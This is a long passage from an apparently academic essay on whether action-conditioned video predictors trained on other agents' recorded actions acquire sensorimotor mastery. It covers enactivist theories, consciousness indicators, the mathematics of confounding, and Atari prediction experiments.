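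A similar condition appears in research on AI consciousness. In 2023, Butlin, Long and colleagues drew up 14 indicators of consciousness from scientific theories. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) reports that they judged no AI system of the time to be conscious, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building systems that satisfy the indicators. One indicator is embodiment, which, as worded in *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* (2024), requires a system to model "output-input contingencies, including some systematic effects", and use the model "in perception or control". Requiring systematic effects helps to exclude programs like the Go player AlphaGo, which predicted what would follow from its moves, but always faced a next position that also depended on its opponent.

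A predictor that never chooses movements does not easily meet the first half of this condition. It outputs frames and takes movements among its inputs, so it models how one input depends on another. A predictor combined with a policy fits the condition much better.

The second half requires use in perception or control, and either is enough. Suppose a predictive system receives video from a real camera that someone else steers. The camera turns left on the spot, and the system predicts that everything stationary will shift 100 pixels to the right. In the next frame, a lamp has shifted by 100 pixels but a cat has shifted by 130. The extra 30 pixels must come from the cat's own movement. The system has used its model in perception, to separate the camera's movement from movement in the world, without controlling anything. An interactive video generator does not normally do this. In use, it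 receives no real frame to compare with its prediction, and training uses the mismatch to adjust the network, not to work out what moved.

Butlin, Long and colleagues don't treat any single indicator as decisive. Their later paper, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems*, uses indicators to adjust one's confidence that a system is conscious. *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* argues that we should remain undecided about whether an AI is conscious even if it has every indicator on the list. A predictor's failure to meet the embodiment condition is therefore modest evidence about whether it has experiences, and more direct evidence about whether it has a sensorimotor skill.

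### Engaging with a world

Seth assumes that mastery is a state inside the agent. Di Paolo's (2014) reply, *The worldly constituents of perceptual presence*, favors the view that mastery also involves the world the agent is dealing with. Di Paolo starts from Seth's idea that presence depends on sensitivity to what could happen as well as to what does. But what could happen is a real feature of how an agent and its surroundings are engaged. Someone walking up a slope is pulled steadily downward, whether or not they are sensitive enough to notice it. A model's inputs include only what actually happened. A model that relates to the world only through such inputs therefore cannot fully determine presence, however rich the model is, though Di Paolo allows that it may affect presence.

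The part of the argument about inputs is weaker for a model that learns from many recordings. A thousand recorded walks over the same slope, with the walkers' actions included, would show what happens after a step in almost any direction, whereas one walk shows only one path. A predictor could learn the downward tendency from these recordings, but it would still not be subject to that tendency itself. This is what matters for Di Paolo, though someone who places mastery inside the agent will see no reason why it should matter.

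Di Paolo also uses one of Seth's examples against him. An ellipse drawn by itself looks like an ellipse, but as the end of a drawn cylinder it looks like a circle seen at an angle. The richer set of predictions changes what the viewer sees but barely changes its perceptual presence, since both drawings lie equally flat on the page. Di Paolo then argues that predictions about unperformed actions can be accurate only if they come from actual engagements and are regularly corrected against the world. A typical predictor meets the first condition, because its predictions come from the engagements of the people who made the recordings, but not the second, because nothing corrects them once training ends.

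Hutto (2005), in *Knowing what?*, doubts that seeing involves knowledge of sensorimotor contingencies at all. He relies on Gilbert Ryle's distinction between knowing how to do something, such as tying a shoelace, and knowing that something is the case. People who can tie a shoelace need not be following rules, even unconsciously. O'Regan and Noë say that mastery of sensorimotor contingencies is practical knowledge, but Hutto finds that their examples suggest knowledge of facts. They describe the feeling of seeing a stationary object as the knowledge that the object would shift one way on the retina if one's eyes moved left. Hutto rewrites this as knowing how to move one's eyes so that the object shifts on the retina, and the claim becomes implausible because hardly anyone has a skill that concerns their retinas.

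A predictor's knowledge looks much like the kind Hutto finds in these examples. It concerns what would appear if the camera turned and does not include the ability to turn a camera. The predictor does have one skill in Ryle's sense, predicting, like a commentator who has never skied but can describe exactly what a ski jumper is about to see.

Hutto then discards mastery altogether. He compares seeing to breathing, which doesn't depend on knowing how lungs work. A falling rock conforms to the law of gravity without being attuned to it, and he thinks the senses conform to their contingencies in the same way. On his view, an experience gets its character from the fact that the image would shift if the eyes moved, whether or not anyone knows this. Hutto adds that people still see when their expectations fail, which would be strange if seeing consisted in having the right ones. If he is correct,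 better predictions bring a predictor no closer to seeing. But his account has difficulty with distorting spectacles. The contingencies change as soon as someone puts the spectacles on, yet the wearer needs days of practice to see properly again, so something the wearer learns must matter too.

In *Enactive Vision*, Myin and Degenaar keep a learned element in their account of perception but describe it without representations. This element is attunement, a sensitivity to how stimuli change with movement, which an organism acquires through a history of interactions. They argue that these interactions change the organism, but that the change need not represent anything, just as a bird's wings suit the air without representing it. Their evidence includes studies of inverting glasses, which show that wearers can adapt if they move freely, but that visual adaptation is very limited when a chin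 rest keeps the head still.

For a predictor, the argument would be that attunement comes from one's own interactions, and a predictor has had none, so it has no attunement. This argument depends little on rejecting representations, because training also leaves a network changed by its past, and one can describe that change without saying that it represents anything. It depends mainly on the claim that the past must consist of the system's own interactions, and the chin-rest studies give this claim only limited support. Keeping the head still removes both the wearer's control and the changes in the image that head movements would have caused. The wearer therefore has less to learn from, unlike a predictor that receives a full record of someone else's movements and their results.

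### A controller and a copy that receives its input

Di Paolo cites a simulation that does keep the sensory input constant. Aguilera, Bedia and colleagues (2013), in *The situated HKB model*, started from an equation that scientists use to describe the coordination of two rhythms, such as the movements of two fingers:

φ̇ = Δω − a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ.

Here φ is the phase difference, or how far one rhythm is ahead of the other, and φ̇ is its rate of change. Δω is the difference between the rhythms' natural frequencies, and a and b determine how strongly the rhythms influence each other.

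Aguilera and colleagues made this equation the controller of a simulated robot that had to climb towards the peak of a stimulus, such as a light. The robot's sensor registers how fast the stimulus is changing, η̇, and a sensitivity s multiplies the reading. With the values they chose, the controller obeys

φ̇ = 1 + sη̇ − 5 sin φ − 2 sin 2φ.

The right motor's speed is proportional to cos φ and the left motor's to cos(φ + 5). The motors move the robot, which changes the stimulus at the sensor and closes the loop. The robot took its most efficient path to the peak at a sensitivity of 2.5. It looped like a corkscrew at lower values and spiraled toward the peak at higher ones.

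They compared this coupled robot with two other controllers. The first was isolated. It used the same equation without the sensor term and always settled at a phase of about 0.11. Its behaviour could not explain why the robot switched from loops to spirals, because the switch depends on the robot and its surroundings together. The second was a copy that received exactly the input the coupled robot was generating, but its own output had no effect.

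The copy's behaviour is easy to work out. Let φ* be its phase. Both phases obey the same equation with the same input, so the input cancels out when one equation is subtracted from the other. Near the resting point, this leaves

φ*(t) − φ(t) = [φ*(0) − φ(0)]e^(−8.87t).

The gap falls to about 1% of its original size in half a second. Without noise, the copy soon has the same internal activity as the robot that is steering.

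The differences that Aguilera and colleagues emphasise appeared when they added independent noise to the two phases. The copy kept straying from the robot, and the gap between them varied about six times as much as the difference between the two sources of noise. But this result does not require coupling. Two copies that received the same recording would stray from each other by about as much, because the shared input cancels out.

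They also plotted φ̇ against φ over a long run, a pattern they call the dynamic signature. The copy's plot looked like a blurred version of the isolated controller's, while the coupled robot's had a quite different shape. But to cover many situations, they reset the robot's phase and position to random values every 20 milliseconds. Near the resting point, a gap between copy and robot closes by only about 16% in that time. The resets therefore gave the copy little time to close the gap, and they probably account for some of the difference between its plot and the robot's.

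Like Held and Hein's carried kitten, the copy resembles a passive model more than an action-conditioned one, because it had no record of the other's actions. In this simulation, a record of both mot speeds would have been enough to calculate the robot's phase at every moment, including the effect of noise. If the motors' top speed is 1, a right-motor speed of 0.88 could mean a phase of 0.5 or −0.5, but the left motor runs at 0.71 in one case and −0.21 in the other. Real animals' movements reveal much less about their internal states, but the example shows that the copy was at a disadvantage partly because it lacked information that a record of actions can supply.

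The copy's output cannot affect its input, whatever record it is given. If perceptual skill consists in the pattern of activity that arises when a controller steers, the copy lacks it, and so does a predictor. The simulation can't establish that skill consists in that pattern. It also contains no learning, so it gives no evidence about what a system can learn from another's actions. Aguilera and colleagues describe it as a proof of concept and leave open whether it applies to real nervous systems.

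### Having needs or goals of one's own

Some researchers think that perceiving something involves registering its relevance, for instance as food or as a threat, and that things are relevant only to a system with needs or goals. They conclude that a predictor does not perceive, however accurate it is, because it has neither.

Rafiee and Sutton apply this line of thought to video generators in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, using an example from a 2024 paper that Noë co-wrote. A system that has learned how traffic lights behave may correctly predict green, yellow and red in order. But it does not understand how the sequence could be changed, and it has no alternative to the pattern it learned if the light breaks down or someone needs to stop the traffic. An enactive system could intervene or explore to find the fault. Rafiee and Sutton conclude that the two systems differ in kind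 rather than in accuracy.

The predictor in this example has two shortcomings, and an action input can remove one of them. If the training recordings include pedestrians pressing the crossing button, an action-conditioned predictor can learn what pressing it does, and so how the sequence could be changed. Rafiee and Sutton themselves list world models among the frameworks that capture some aspects of the coupling between action and perception. The other shortcoming remains, because the predictor does not press the button and is not affected by whether the traffic stops.

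Rafiee and Sutton analyse this second shortcoming by asking whether a system evaluates its own behaviour and whether it is the source of the standard it uses. Systems that learn from labelled examples do neither. Reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards, evaluate their behaviour, but designers choose the rewards. Agents that reward themselves for learning something new come closer to having their own standards, but Rafiee and Sutton think no AI system has fully achieved this. A frame predictor belongs with the systems that learn from labelled examples, because the recorded next frame determines whether its prediction was right. Rafiee and Sutton also acknowledge that it is unclear what would count as self-maintenance in a machine. It might involve the machine's battery, the state of its hardware or its learned skills.

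Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, contrast AI training with the way animals learn. An action-conditioned predictor can fit their definition of a world model. But they call training passive whenever people select the data instead of the learner gathering it, so training a predictor on recorded actions is also passive.

Animals, in contrast, have needs and goals from the outset. They regulate their energy and temperature, and can tell whether an outcome was good or bad by how well this regulation succeeds. Seth's later work similarly suggests that brains may have evolved to predict because prediction helps keep the body alive. When animals move, they also send a copy of the motor command, or of its expected effects, to their sensory systems, which can then discount changes the animals caused themselves. A predictor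 can similarly discount the effects of a camera's movement, as in the cat example, but it has no actions of its own to distinguish from other people's.

Pezzulo and colleagues are cautious about the implications for AI. They say it is unclear which features of biological learning are essential, and that active and passive learning might produce similar representations in some domains, such as space. Camera-driven predictors also have the most to learn about space, so this concession applies to much of what an action-conditioned video model does.

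O'Regan and Noë credited a missile with mastery of the contingencies of tracking aircraft, even though its purpose came entirely from the engineers who built it and nothing mattered to it. This is a further difficulty for the view that mastery requires having needs of one's own. Such needs may be necessary for experience, or for the open-ended learning that animals do, but requiring them for mastery is stricter than anything in the original theory.

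### People who see without moving themselves

All four views have to account for people who see without controlling their movements. A passenger in a wheelchair pushed by someone else can see but still chooses where to look, so a person with complete paralysis, including of the eyes, is a better test. Each view's answer depends on whether it requires a perceiver to exercise mastery now, to have exercised it once, or only to have it available.

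If seeing required people to exercise mastery through movement at every moment, paralysis would end sight. Laflaquière and colleagues come closest to implying this, since their definition, taken literally, means that a person with no possible movements to choose between does not perceive. They also define perception as the ability to classify inputs by how the agent can transform them, but a paralysed person can no longer transform them. The embodiment indicator avoids the problem because a system can meet it by using its model of contingencies in perception rather than control. A paralysed person on a moving hospital bed can still tell that the bed is moving and the corridor is not. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) restates the indicator as a capacity to model contingencies and use the model, which a person can keep without exercising it at every moment.

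The more common answer is to require past exercise. O'Regan and Noë required that a paralysed person once had some control over their visual input. Myin and Degenaar call experience in paralysis derivative, meaning that its character depends mainly on past interactions and little on present ones. They argue that ordinary perception also relies on the past. For example, a person who touches a bottle with a few fingertips feels a whole bottle because of earlier experience with bottles.

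These answers differ for a person who has never been able to move. On Seth's 2014 theory, this person can have mastery if their brain has somehow acquired the right model. Myin and Degenaar's account implies that the person has no attunement of their own to draw on. The requirement of needs or goals does not determine whether the person has mastery, because they have a living body to maintain even though it cannot move.

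Two biological findings suggest that parts of a model can exist before the relevant experience, though neither shows that mastery can develop without any movement. Pezzulo and colleagues report that grid cells, which help mammals keep track of their location, can be active before an animal has explored any space, and that movement then brings this activity into line with the world. They also describe recordings of 109 neurons in a worm that could not move. The neurons still went through patterns that correspond to crawling forwards, reversing and turning. But these patterns concern the movements themselves, not how sensory input changes with them, and the worm had presumably crawled before the researchers restrained it.

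Treating past exercise as part of mastery itself also raises a problem. A paralysed person's past can affect what they see now only through its lasting effects on their brain and body. If training could produce the same abilities in another way, it is hard to see why the missing history should count against them. Myin and Degenaar can reply that attunement is always to particular surroundings, so an internal state is only part of attunement. But a paralysed person who wakes in an unfamiliar hospital sees it at once, so the relevant surroundings must be more general than the places the person has explored. They might be a world of solid objects in ordinary light, which recordings also show.

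Seth's requirement that the knowledge merely be available is the most lenient, but it covers two different situations. A paralysed person's knowledge still helps them recognise what they see, follow what moves and plan what to ask for, and it would guide their limbs again if their nerves recovered. A predictor's knowledge could guide actions if an engineer connected it to a policy, but until then it guides only the next prediction. The paralysed person's case shows that seeing doesn't require present movement, but it doesn't directly support the idea that a predictor sees, because the person also has a past of moving, bodily needs, and other uses for what they know. Whether a system can gain the same knowledge from records of other people's movements as from moving itself is a question about learning, which the arguments over mastery don't settle.

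## Mathematical results on what recorded actions add

Some things about a world cannot be learned from any number of pictures of it, because worlds that work differently can produce the same pictures. Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2019), in *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments*, prove a version of this for still images. For example, in one world the action "next" might change an agent's colour from red to green, green to blue and blue to red, while in another it changes the colours in the reverse order. The same unordered set of images could come from either world, so nobody could work out from it what "next" does to a red agent. A single record of the form (red, "next", green) is enough to tell which world it is.

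Their theorem concerns representations that mirror a world's symmetries. A symmetry here is a reversible change that affects some features of the world and leaves others alone, as moving upwards changes an object's height but not its left-right position. A representation f, which turns each state w of the world into a code, mirrors a symmetry g if

f(g · w) = g · f(w).

Changing the world and then encoding it must give the same code as encoding it first and then applying the matching change to the code. A representation that satisfies this equation in one world fails in any world with the same states but a different effect of g, and one can't tell from the stills which world they came from. The paper's formula for the number of alternative worlds gives 3! − 1 = 5 for the colour loop, which is too many because orders that differ only in their starting colour describe the same world. The correct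 number is one, which is enough for the proof.

By "interaction" in their title, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues mean that the training data consist of transitions, each with an observation, an action and the next observation. This is weaker than the word suggests, because the agent doesn't have to choose its own actions. The proof would be the same if someone else had chosen them all.

They also trained networks on a disc that moves up, down, left or right on a plane whose opposite edges join up. A network that saw only still images learned codes that matched the disc's two coordinates, up to scale. It had no information about how the four actions change these codes, so a second network had to learn that from transitions. In another version, a single network learned both together and represented each action as a matrix, as in the simplified theory that Pak describes. Because the edges join,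 each direction of movement forms a loop, and the correct matrix for a step is a rotation. After training on 15,000 transitions, the mean squared error between the learned and ideal matrices was on the order of 0.0001.

The theorem does not cover video, which keeps its frames in order. If "next" is the only action, a video of the agent turning from red to green already rules out one of the two worlds. But some worlds can't be distinguished even with ordered frames. In one such pair, the agent's colour advances by itself in a random half of all seconds in the first world, and in the second it advances only when the player presses a key, which the player does in a random half of all seconds. Videos from this pair have the same statistics. A learner can tell them apart from a record of the key presses, because in the first world the colour changes just as often without a press as with one. Recorded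 actions thus allow a learner to separate changes that depend on movement from changes that would have happened anyway.

### The dimension of space

*Is There Something Out There?* (Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal, 2003) uses this separation to work out how many dimensions space has. The simulated organism doesn't initially know how its sensors and effectors are connected, or even that there is a space around it.

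The idea goes back to the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who noticed that movement can cancel some sensory changes but not others. The Neurorobotics Project's *Inferring Space from Sensorimotor Dependencies*, which documents a reimplementation of the 2003 paper, gives the example of an object that moves a metre away. Its image shrinks, but the observer can restore it by walking a metre forward. If the object turned from red to green, no movement would restore the original sensation. Poincaré thought our notion of space originates in the changes that movement can cancel.

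To count them, let the sensory input S depend on the motor state M and the environment E, so that S = φ(M, E). For small changes,

dS = (∂φ/∂M) dM + (∂φ/∂E) dE.

Let p be the number of independent ways in which the input varies when only the body moves, e the number when only the environment changes, and b the number when both do. Any variation that either of them can produce counts twice in p + e but once in b. The number of such shared variations is therefore

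d = p + e − b.

For example, two flat sheets of card that cross in a room each have two dimensions and together span three, so they share 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 dimension, the line where they cross. A rigid body in three-dimensional space can move in three independent directions and turn about three axes, so an organism in such a space should find d = 6.

In *Perception of the structure of the physical world*, Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues got this result with a more robust algorithm and a virtual rat's head. The head had two eyes, two ears and eight whiskers, and was surrounded by nine small lights. Random motor commands moved the head and eyes and opened or closed the pupils and eyelids. The algorithm received the readings of the 90 sensors randomly mixed into 300 numbers, much like the signals in O'Regan and Noë's vessel with the scrambled cables. Movement alone produced 14 independent variations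 rather than 16, the number of motor parameters, because in each eye the pupil and eyelids both just control how much light gets in. The lights alone produced 27, three for each light, and movement and lights together produced 35. So d = 14 + 27 − 35 = 6. The algorithm started with uncoordinated twitches, but it also found motor commands that moved the head rigidly.

A passive learner that watched everything move at once could measure only the 35, and this number does not determine the 6, since 20 + 20 − 5 also makes 35. The algorithm also needs to know when the body moved and when it did not. The commands were random, so a learner with a log of another rat's commands and sensations could do the same calculation. But the method also requires knowing when the environment was still, which a log of commands doesn't show. In the simulation, the experimenters held the lights in place, but a learner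 using ordinary recordings would have to work out when the environment was still.

The method also needs very small movements. Laflaquière, Argentieri and colleagues (2018), in *A Non-linear Approach to Space Dimension Perception by a Naive Agent*, simulated a head with nine angles of movement and three lights that could slide over a sphere around it. The correct answer is 9 + 6 − 12 = 3, for the three rotations of the head. A standard linear analysis worked well when no movement exceeded a millionth of a degree, but got worse as movements grew, because the relation between movement and sensation is non-linear. A non-linear analysis did badly at every size of movement. They attributed this to the data, which varied far more in some directions than in others, and proposed that the agent change its movements to make the variation more even. This is a practical advantage of controlling the movements,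 since a learner with a fixed record can't collect better data.

The formula also counts non-spatial changes that the body can undo, so it gives the right answer for space only if nothing except position can change in this way. According to the Neurorobotics Project's documentation, half-closing the eyes can cancel a doubling in brightness. The rat's lights never changed in brightness, but if they could have brightened and dimmed together, its pupils could have cancelled this too, and the count would have been 14 + 28 − 35 = 7.

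### A map of space from prediction

Philipona's algorithm is designed to find spatial structure. Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz (2019), in *Unsupervised Emergence of Egocentric Spatial Structure from Sensorimotor Prediction*, asked whether a network would pick up such structure just by learning to predict. One part of their network turns a motor state, such as the joint angles of an arm, into a code of three numbers. Another part predicts the next sensation from the present sensation and the codes for the present and next motor states. Training penalises only prediction errors, so nothing forces the codes to resemble positions in space.

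They tried it on an abstract grid and on a simulated three-part arm that carried a 16-by-16-pixel camera around a room of random objects. In both cases, they varied when the surroundings moved:

- When the surroundings moved during every step, the network predicted badly. On the grid, its codes for motor states had no spatial order.
- When the surroundings never moved, the codes captured which camera positions are neighbours.
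- When the surroundings moved only between steps, the codes also captured relative distances, so they formed a proper map.

Several postures of the arm can put the camera in the same place, and these postures always give the same view. Giving them the same code helps a network predict, because it can apply what it learns about one posture to all the others. Learning distances takes more evidence, which comes from shifts of the room. After a shift, the same pair of views recurs with a different pair of postures, which shows that the two movements are equally long.

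The results for the room were less clear-cut. Its walls limited what was visible from each posture, so the codes picked up some spatial order even when the room moved during every step. When the room never moved, distant places that looked alike sometimes got similar codes.

Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz liken the case where the surroundings move during every step to the data that a passive agent usually receives. But in all three cases the network received full motor information, and it never chose a movement, because the postures were random. The outcome depended on whether the surroundings stayed still during each movement. Recordings made by someone else can meet this condition. Shifting the room around the arm's base is equivalent to shifting the base within the room, so a person who walks through a house where nothing else is moving and looks around at each stop would produce suitable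 data.

*Grounding the Experience of a Visual Field through Sensorimotor Contingencies* (Laflaquière, 2018) makes a stronger claim. The human retina is much finer at its centre than at its edge, so the same corner of a table produces quite different signals depending on where its image falls. Nothing in the signals shows that they come from the same corner. Laflaquière argues that an agent can discover this only by moving its eye and noting which signal turns into which, never by passively processing the signals. His simulated eye had a sharp central patch and eight coarser ones around it, and it learned the correspondences from eight kinds of eye movement. It too moved at random. The argument therefore counts against learning from images without movements, but it gives no reason to think the movements must be the learner's own.

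### Seeing a button pressed and pressing it

The movements were random in nearly all of these simulations. People who play games or drive cars act for reasons that a recording may not show. This creates a risk of confounding, in which a hidden factor affects both the recorded action and its apparent result, so the action's effect can't be read correctly from the recording. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, gives the example of a doctor who adjusts the dose to a patient's sensitivity, which the records omit. According to *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026), confounding can also occur when the recorded agent had better sensors than the learner will have.

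Statisticians write p(result | action) for how often a result occurs when someone is seen taking the action. They write p(result | do(action)) for how often it would occur if the action were set from outside, regardless of the hidden factor. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) stresses that the two can differ substantially even for the same action in the same visible circumstances.

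A door and a button show how large the gap can get. The door opens if someone presses the button while a lamp is lit. The lamp is lit half of the time, and it is out of the camera's view, but the player can see it. The player presses in 90% of the rounds when the lamp is lit and in 10% of the rounds when it isn't. In 1,000 rounds, this gives:

| | Lamp lit | Lamp unlit |
|---|---|---|
| Player presses | 450 (door opens) | 50 (door stays shut) |
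| Player does not press | 50 (door stays shut) | 450 (door stays shut) |

The door opened after 450 of the 500 presses, so P(open | press) = 0.9. But someone who can't see the lamp and presses in every round will open the door only when the lamp is lit, which is half the time. So P(open | do(press)) = 0.5.

Recording a million rounds would not help, because the proportion would still be 0.9. The table already has entries in all four cells, so missing cases are not the problem. Random pressing would help. If the player tosses a coin to decide, each cell gets about 250 rounds, the door opens after about 250 of 500 presses, and the record gives 0.5. The coin need not be fair, since a player who presses in 80% of rounds regardless of the lamp opens the door 400 times in 800 presses, which is also 0.5. Either the learner or somebody else can toss the coin, as long as the lamp doesn't affect the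 toss. The original record would also have been enough if the camera had shown the lamp, because a predictor could then have learned that pressing always opens the door when the lamp is lit and never when it is unlit, which is true for anyone who presses.

A probability of 0.9 is a good forecast of what happens when the recorded player presses, but it is wrong for a new user who can't see the lamp. With a predictor trained on the record, that user finds that the door opens nine times in ten. If the user turned the virtual camera towards the lamp, a predictor that had learned from some footage of it would tend to show it lit, because it was nearly always lit when the recorded player pressed.

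With the lamp out of view, the learner cannot detect the problem from the record. A world with no lamp and a faulty button that works nine times in ten would produce the same visible data if its player pressed the button half of the time. In that world, 0.9 would be correct. This resembles the two colour loops, except that here the learner has the actions and still can't tell which world it is in. Someone with access to the real button could find out by pressing it 100 times at random moments and seeing whether the door opened about 50 times or about 90.

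Hidden factors can distort only some of the sensorimotor contingencies a predictor learns. They can't distort what it learns about how far the image of a stationary scene shifts when a camera turns on the spot, but they can distort what it learns about what comes into view. If players often turn left because they have heard an enemy there, a predictor without sound will learn that turning left tends to make enemies appear. The link between head turns and missed shots in the basketball study by Jun, Nguyen-Truong and their colleagues is another example.

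### Models that take their own actions as evidence

The error gets worse when a model begins to act on what it has learned. The smallest example in *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) has two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The training record comes from an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. A model without information about the prize's location correctly predicts that the expert will open each box with probability 0.5 and then find the prize. If the model then picks a box by sampling from this prediction, it still predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, although its real chance is 0.5. The expert's choice always indicated where the prize was, and the model treats its own choice as the same kind of evidence. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

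The correction is to treat the model's own action as set from outside. Let θ be the hidden state, a the action and o what follows. When an expert acts, the right way to update one's belief about θ is

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a),

where P(a | θ) is how likely the expert was to choose a, given knowledge of θ. When the model acts without that knowledge, its choice says nothing about θ, and the middle term has to go:

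P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a).

Ortega and colleagues compared the two rules on a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with 0.25. The recorded expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each other arm 10% of the time. If a model pulls arm 3 and gets nothing, the odds that arm 3 rather than arm 1 is the best should fall to a third, because arm 3 is three times as likely to fail if arm 1 is the best. But a model that keeps the middle term also multiplies those odds by six, because an expert would be six times as likely to pull arm 3 if it were the best. The odds on arm 3 therefore double after a failure. In one of the three sample runs with this rule, the model pulled the same wrong arm 19 times out of 20, though it paid out only five times. In another run, it also settled on a wrong arm. With the corrected rule, the model had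 largely settled on the best arm by the end of all three runs.

An action-conditioned predictor does not choose actions, but it can make the same error with a user's actions. It treats a button press as evidence that the lamp is lit, because the player in its training data could see the lamp. Engineers cannot simply delete the faulty term from a trained network, because the network has learned the overall relation between inputs and outputs, not the separate terms. Its input also does not show whether an action came from an informed player or an uninformed user, since "press" looks the same in both cases. Ortega and colleagues suggest treating an observed action and the same action set from outside as two different symbols in practice. They compare this to the copies of motor commands that the brain sends to its sensory systems.

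Their proposed training method needs the expert to be present. After each choice the model makes, the expert gives the right one, and training adjusts the model towards it. With only recordings, the method fails as soon as the model's choice differs from the recorded one, because the recording doesn't show what would have followed the model's choice. Continuing from another recording that contains that choice doesn't help, since the hidden state may have been different there. Ortega and colleagues point out that even a record of every possible sequence would not solve this, and in 2021 they regarded it as an open problem.

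These results also show when it does no harm. The two rules agree if no hidden factor is at work, and nearly agree if the observations reveal the hidden factor. Suppose the lamp keeps the same state for a whole game. After one press, the door reveals whether the lamp is lit, and a predictor with that frame in its memory will be right about every later press, so only the first prediction is affected. If the lamp changes at random in each round, earlier frames don't help.

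### Learning to experiment from other people's records

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that a learner that never acts can still learn more than correlations, because the data it receives may come from someone else's interventions. For example, a person reading a scientific paper learns the results of interventions without having taken part in them.

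Their first experiment used networks of five variables, A to E, some of which influenced others. An expert set each variable in turn, observed the effects on the rest, and then used the results to make a chosen variable as large as possible. The learner trained only by imitating recordings of this expert. In all of its training networks, D had no influence on E, even indirectly. The researchers then let the learner act for itself in networks where the strongest influence on E ran through D. It experimented, found the new link and got close to the best possible reward. Its choices were closer to optimal than those of simple rules, such as repeating whatever had produced the highest value, or those of strategies based on correlations. In a version with ten variables, of which only five mattered at a time, it learned to experiment on just those five, including in combinations it had never seen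 the expert test.

This is consistent with Ortega and colleagues' result because the two experts differ in what they know. The expert with the boxes knows the hidden state from the start, and the record doesn't show how. Lampinen and colleagues' expert begins without that knowledge. It works through the variables in an order that doesn't depend on how they are connected, and by the time it pursues the goal, the record contains all the findings behind its choice, so no hidden factor connects its actions with their results.

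When a record does leave the cause ambiguous, the missing information must come from another source. In another experiment, the rewarded object differed from the others in colour, shape and texture, so learners could not tell from the rewards which feature mattered. Learners that also trained to predict short explanations, such as a remark that the object was the only square one, later chose by the feature the explanations had mentioned. Lampinen and colleagues do not claim that passive learning is as good as active learning or that confounding is harmless. Their networks were small and contained no loops of influence, and their learners could choose from only a few experiments.

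The learners in this study acquired a policy as well as expectations, and they found the link from D to E by acting on the system itself. An action-conditioned predictor acquires only expectations and has no opportunity to act on the system. Its user can press the virtual button repeatedly, but this only shows them what the predictor has learned. If the predictor has learned something wrong, the virtual door will still open nine times in ten.

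### When other agents' actions suffice

Let h stand for everything the predictor has received so far, including past frames and actions, with a for the action and o for the next observation. Recordings of other agents are enough, given sufficient data and a flexible enough model, under three conditions:

- The record includes the actions.
- Every action of interest sometimes occurs in every situation of interest, so that p(a | h) > 0.
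- No factor missing from h influences both the action and what follows.

Together they guarantee that

p(o | h, do(a)) = p(o | h, a).

The left-hand side of the equation is the sensorimotor environment, as far as h reveals the situation, and training estimates the right-hand side. The equation has no term for who chose the actions.

Each condition can fail by itself. If the actions weren't recorded, a learner can try to infer them from the video, but *Causally Debiased Latent Action Model for Embodied Action-Conditioned World Models* (2026) reports that such inferred actions also respond to camera shifts. If coverage is poor, as with the player who always steps towards the centre of a bump, a predictor can match the record while ignoring its action input. Nam and colleagues point out that it may then learn only an average over the player's choices, which makes it a passive model again for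 that part of the world. More varied recordings can fix poor coverage, but they can fix confounding only if the new actions are independent of the hidden factor.

Standard methods of learning a model from recordings also fail under confounding. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025) describe these methods as fundamentally inconsistent when a hidden context affects the data, because the recorded transitions and rewards differ from those that would follow if a new policy set the actions. They correct for this with proxies, which are observed variables that carry some information about the hidden context.

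The door shows how a proxy can help. Say the frames include a faint glow that matches the state of the lamp 80% of the time, whether or not anyone presses. Just adding the glow to the predictor's inputs achieves little. Averaged over rounds with and without the glow, the predicted chance that a press opens the door falls only from 0.9 to about 0.83. But a learner that knows how reliable the glow is can recover the hidden counts. The record contains 370 presses with the glow and 130 without. If x presses happened with the lamp lit and y with it unlit, then

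0.8x + 0.2y = 370 and 0.2x + 0.8y = 130,

which gives x = 450 and y = 50, as in the table. The same calculation places all 450 openings in rounds when the lamp was lit, and shows that it was lit in half of all rounds, so that setting the press gives 0.5. If the glow matched the lamp only half of the time, the left-hand sides of the two equations would be identical and there would be no way to solve for x and y. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos's method depends on an invertibility condition, which excludes uninformative proxies of this kind. It corrects the expected rewards and combines them with transitions averaged over the recorded behaviour, so it is more directly useful for judging policies than for predicting frames.

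*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* reports tests of a simpler approach in three simulated tasks with a hidden factor. Policies given a noisy proxy for the factor earned about 65% more reward than policies without it. Some of this gain may be unrelated to confounding, since the proxy would help a policy choose well even if the recorded actions had been random.

Collecting its own data gives an agent one advantage. If its policy uses only information that its predictor also receives, plus some randomness, then no hidden factor can influence its actions, and the data are guaranteed to be free of confounding. A learner that uses another agent's recordings has to assume this. The guarantee depends on the shared information, so if a robot's policy uses a touch sensor that its predictor can't access, the robot's own actions can mislead the predictor, as the player's presses did. Another agent's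 recordings are also free of confounding if its actions were random. The predictor in Ha and Schmidhuber's racing agent learned from random driving, so its data were not confounded, though a random driver probably sees little of the track.

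## Training experiments with predictors that learn from others' actions

A network trained on a record of someone else's actions may not learn what the actions do, even if the record contains everything it needs. Training rewards only low prediction error, which a network can sometimes achieve while learning very little about the actions. Experiments since 2015 show when this happens and what helps.

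### Atari games

*Action-Conditional Video Prediction using Deep Networks in Atari Games* (Oh et al., 2015) trained networks to predict the screens of five games, using about 500,000 training frames per game. The actions came from a game-playing program made to act at random 30% of the time. These recordings come close to meeting all three conditions for learning from another agent. They include the actions, and the random moves gave every action some chance of being taken in each situation the program reached. The program chose its other moves from the last four frames, which the networks also received, so it acted on little information that the networks lacked.

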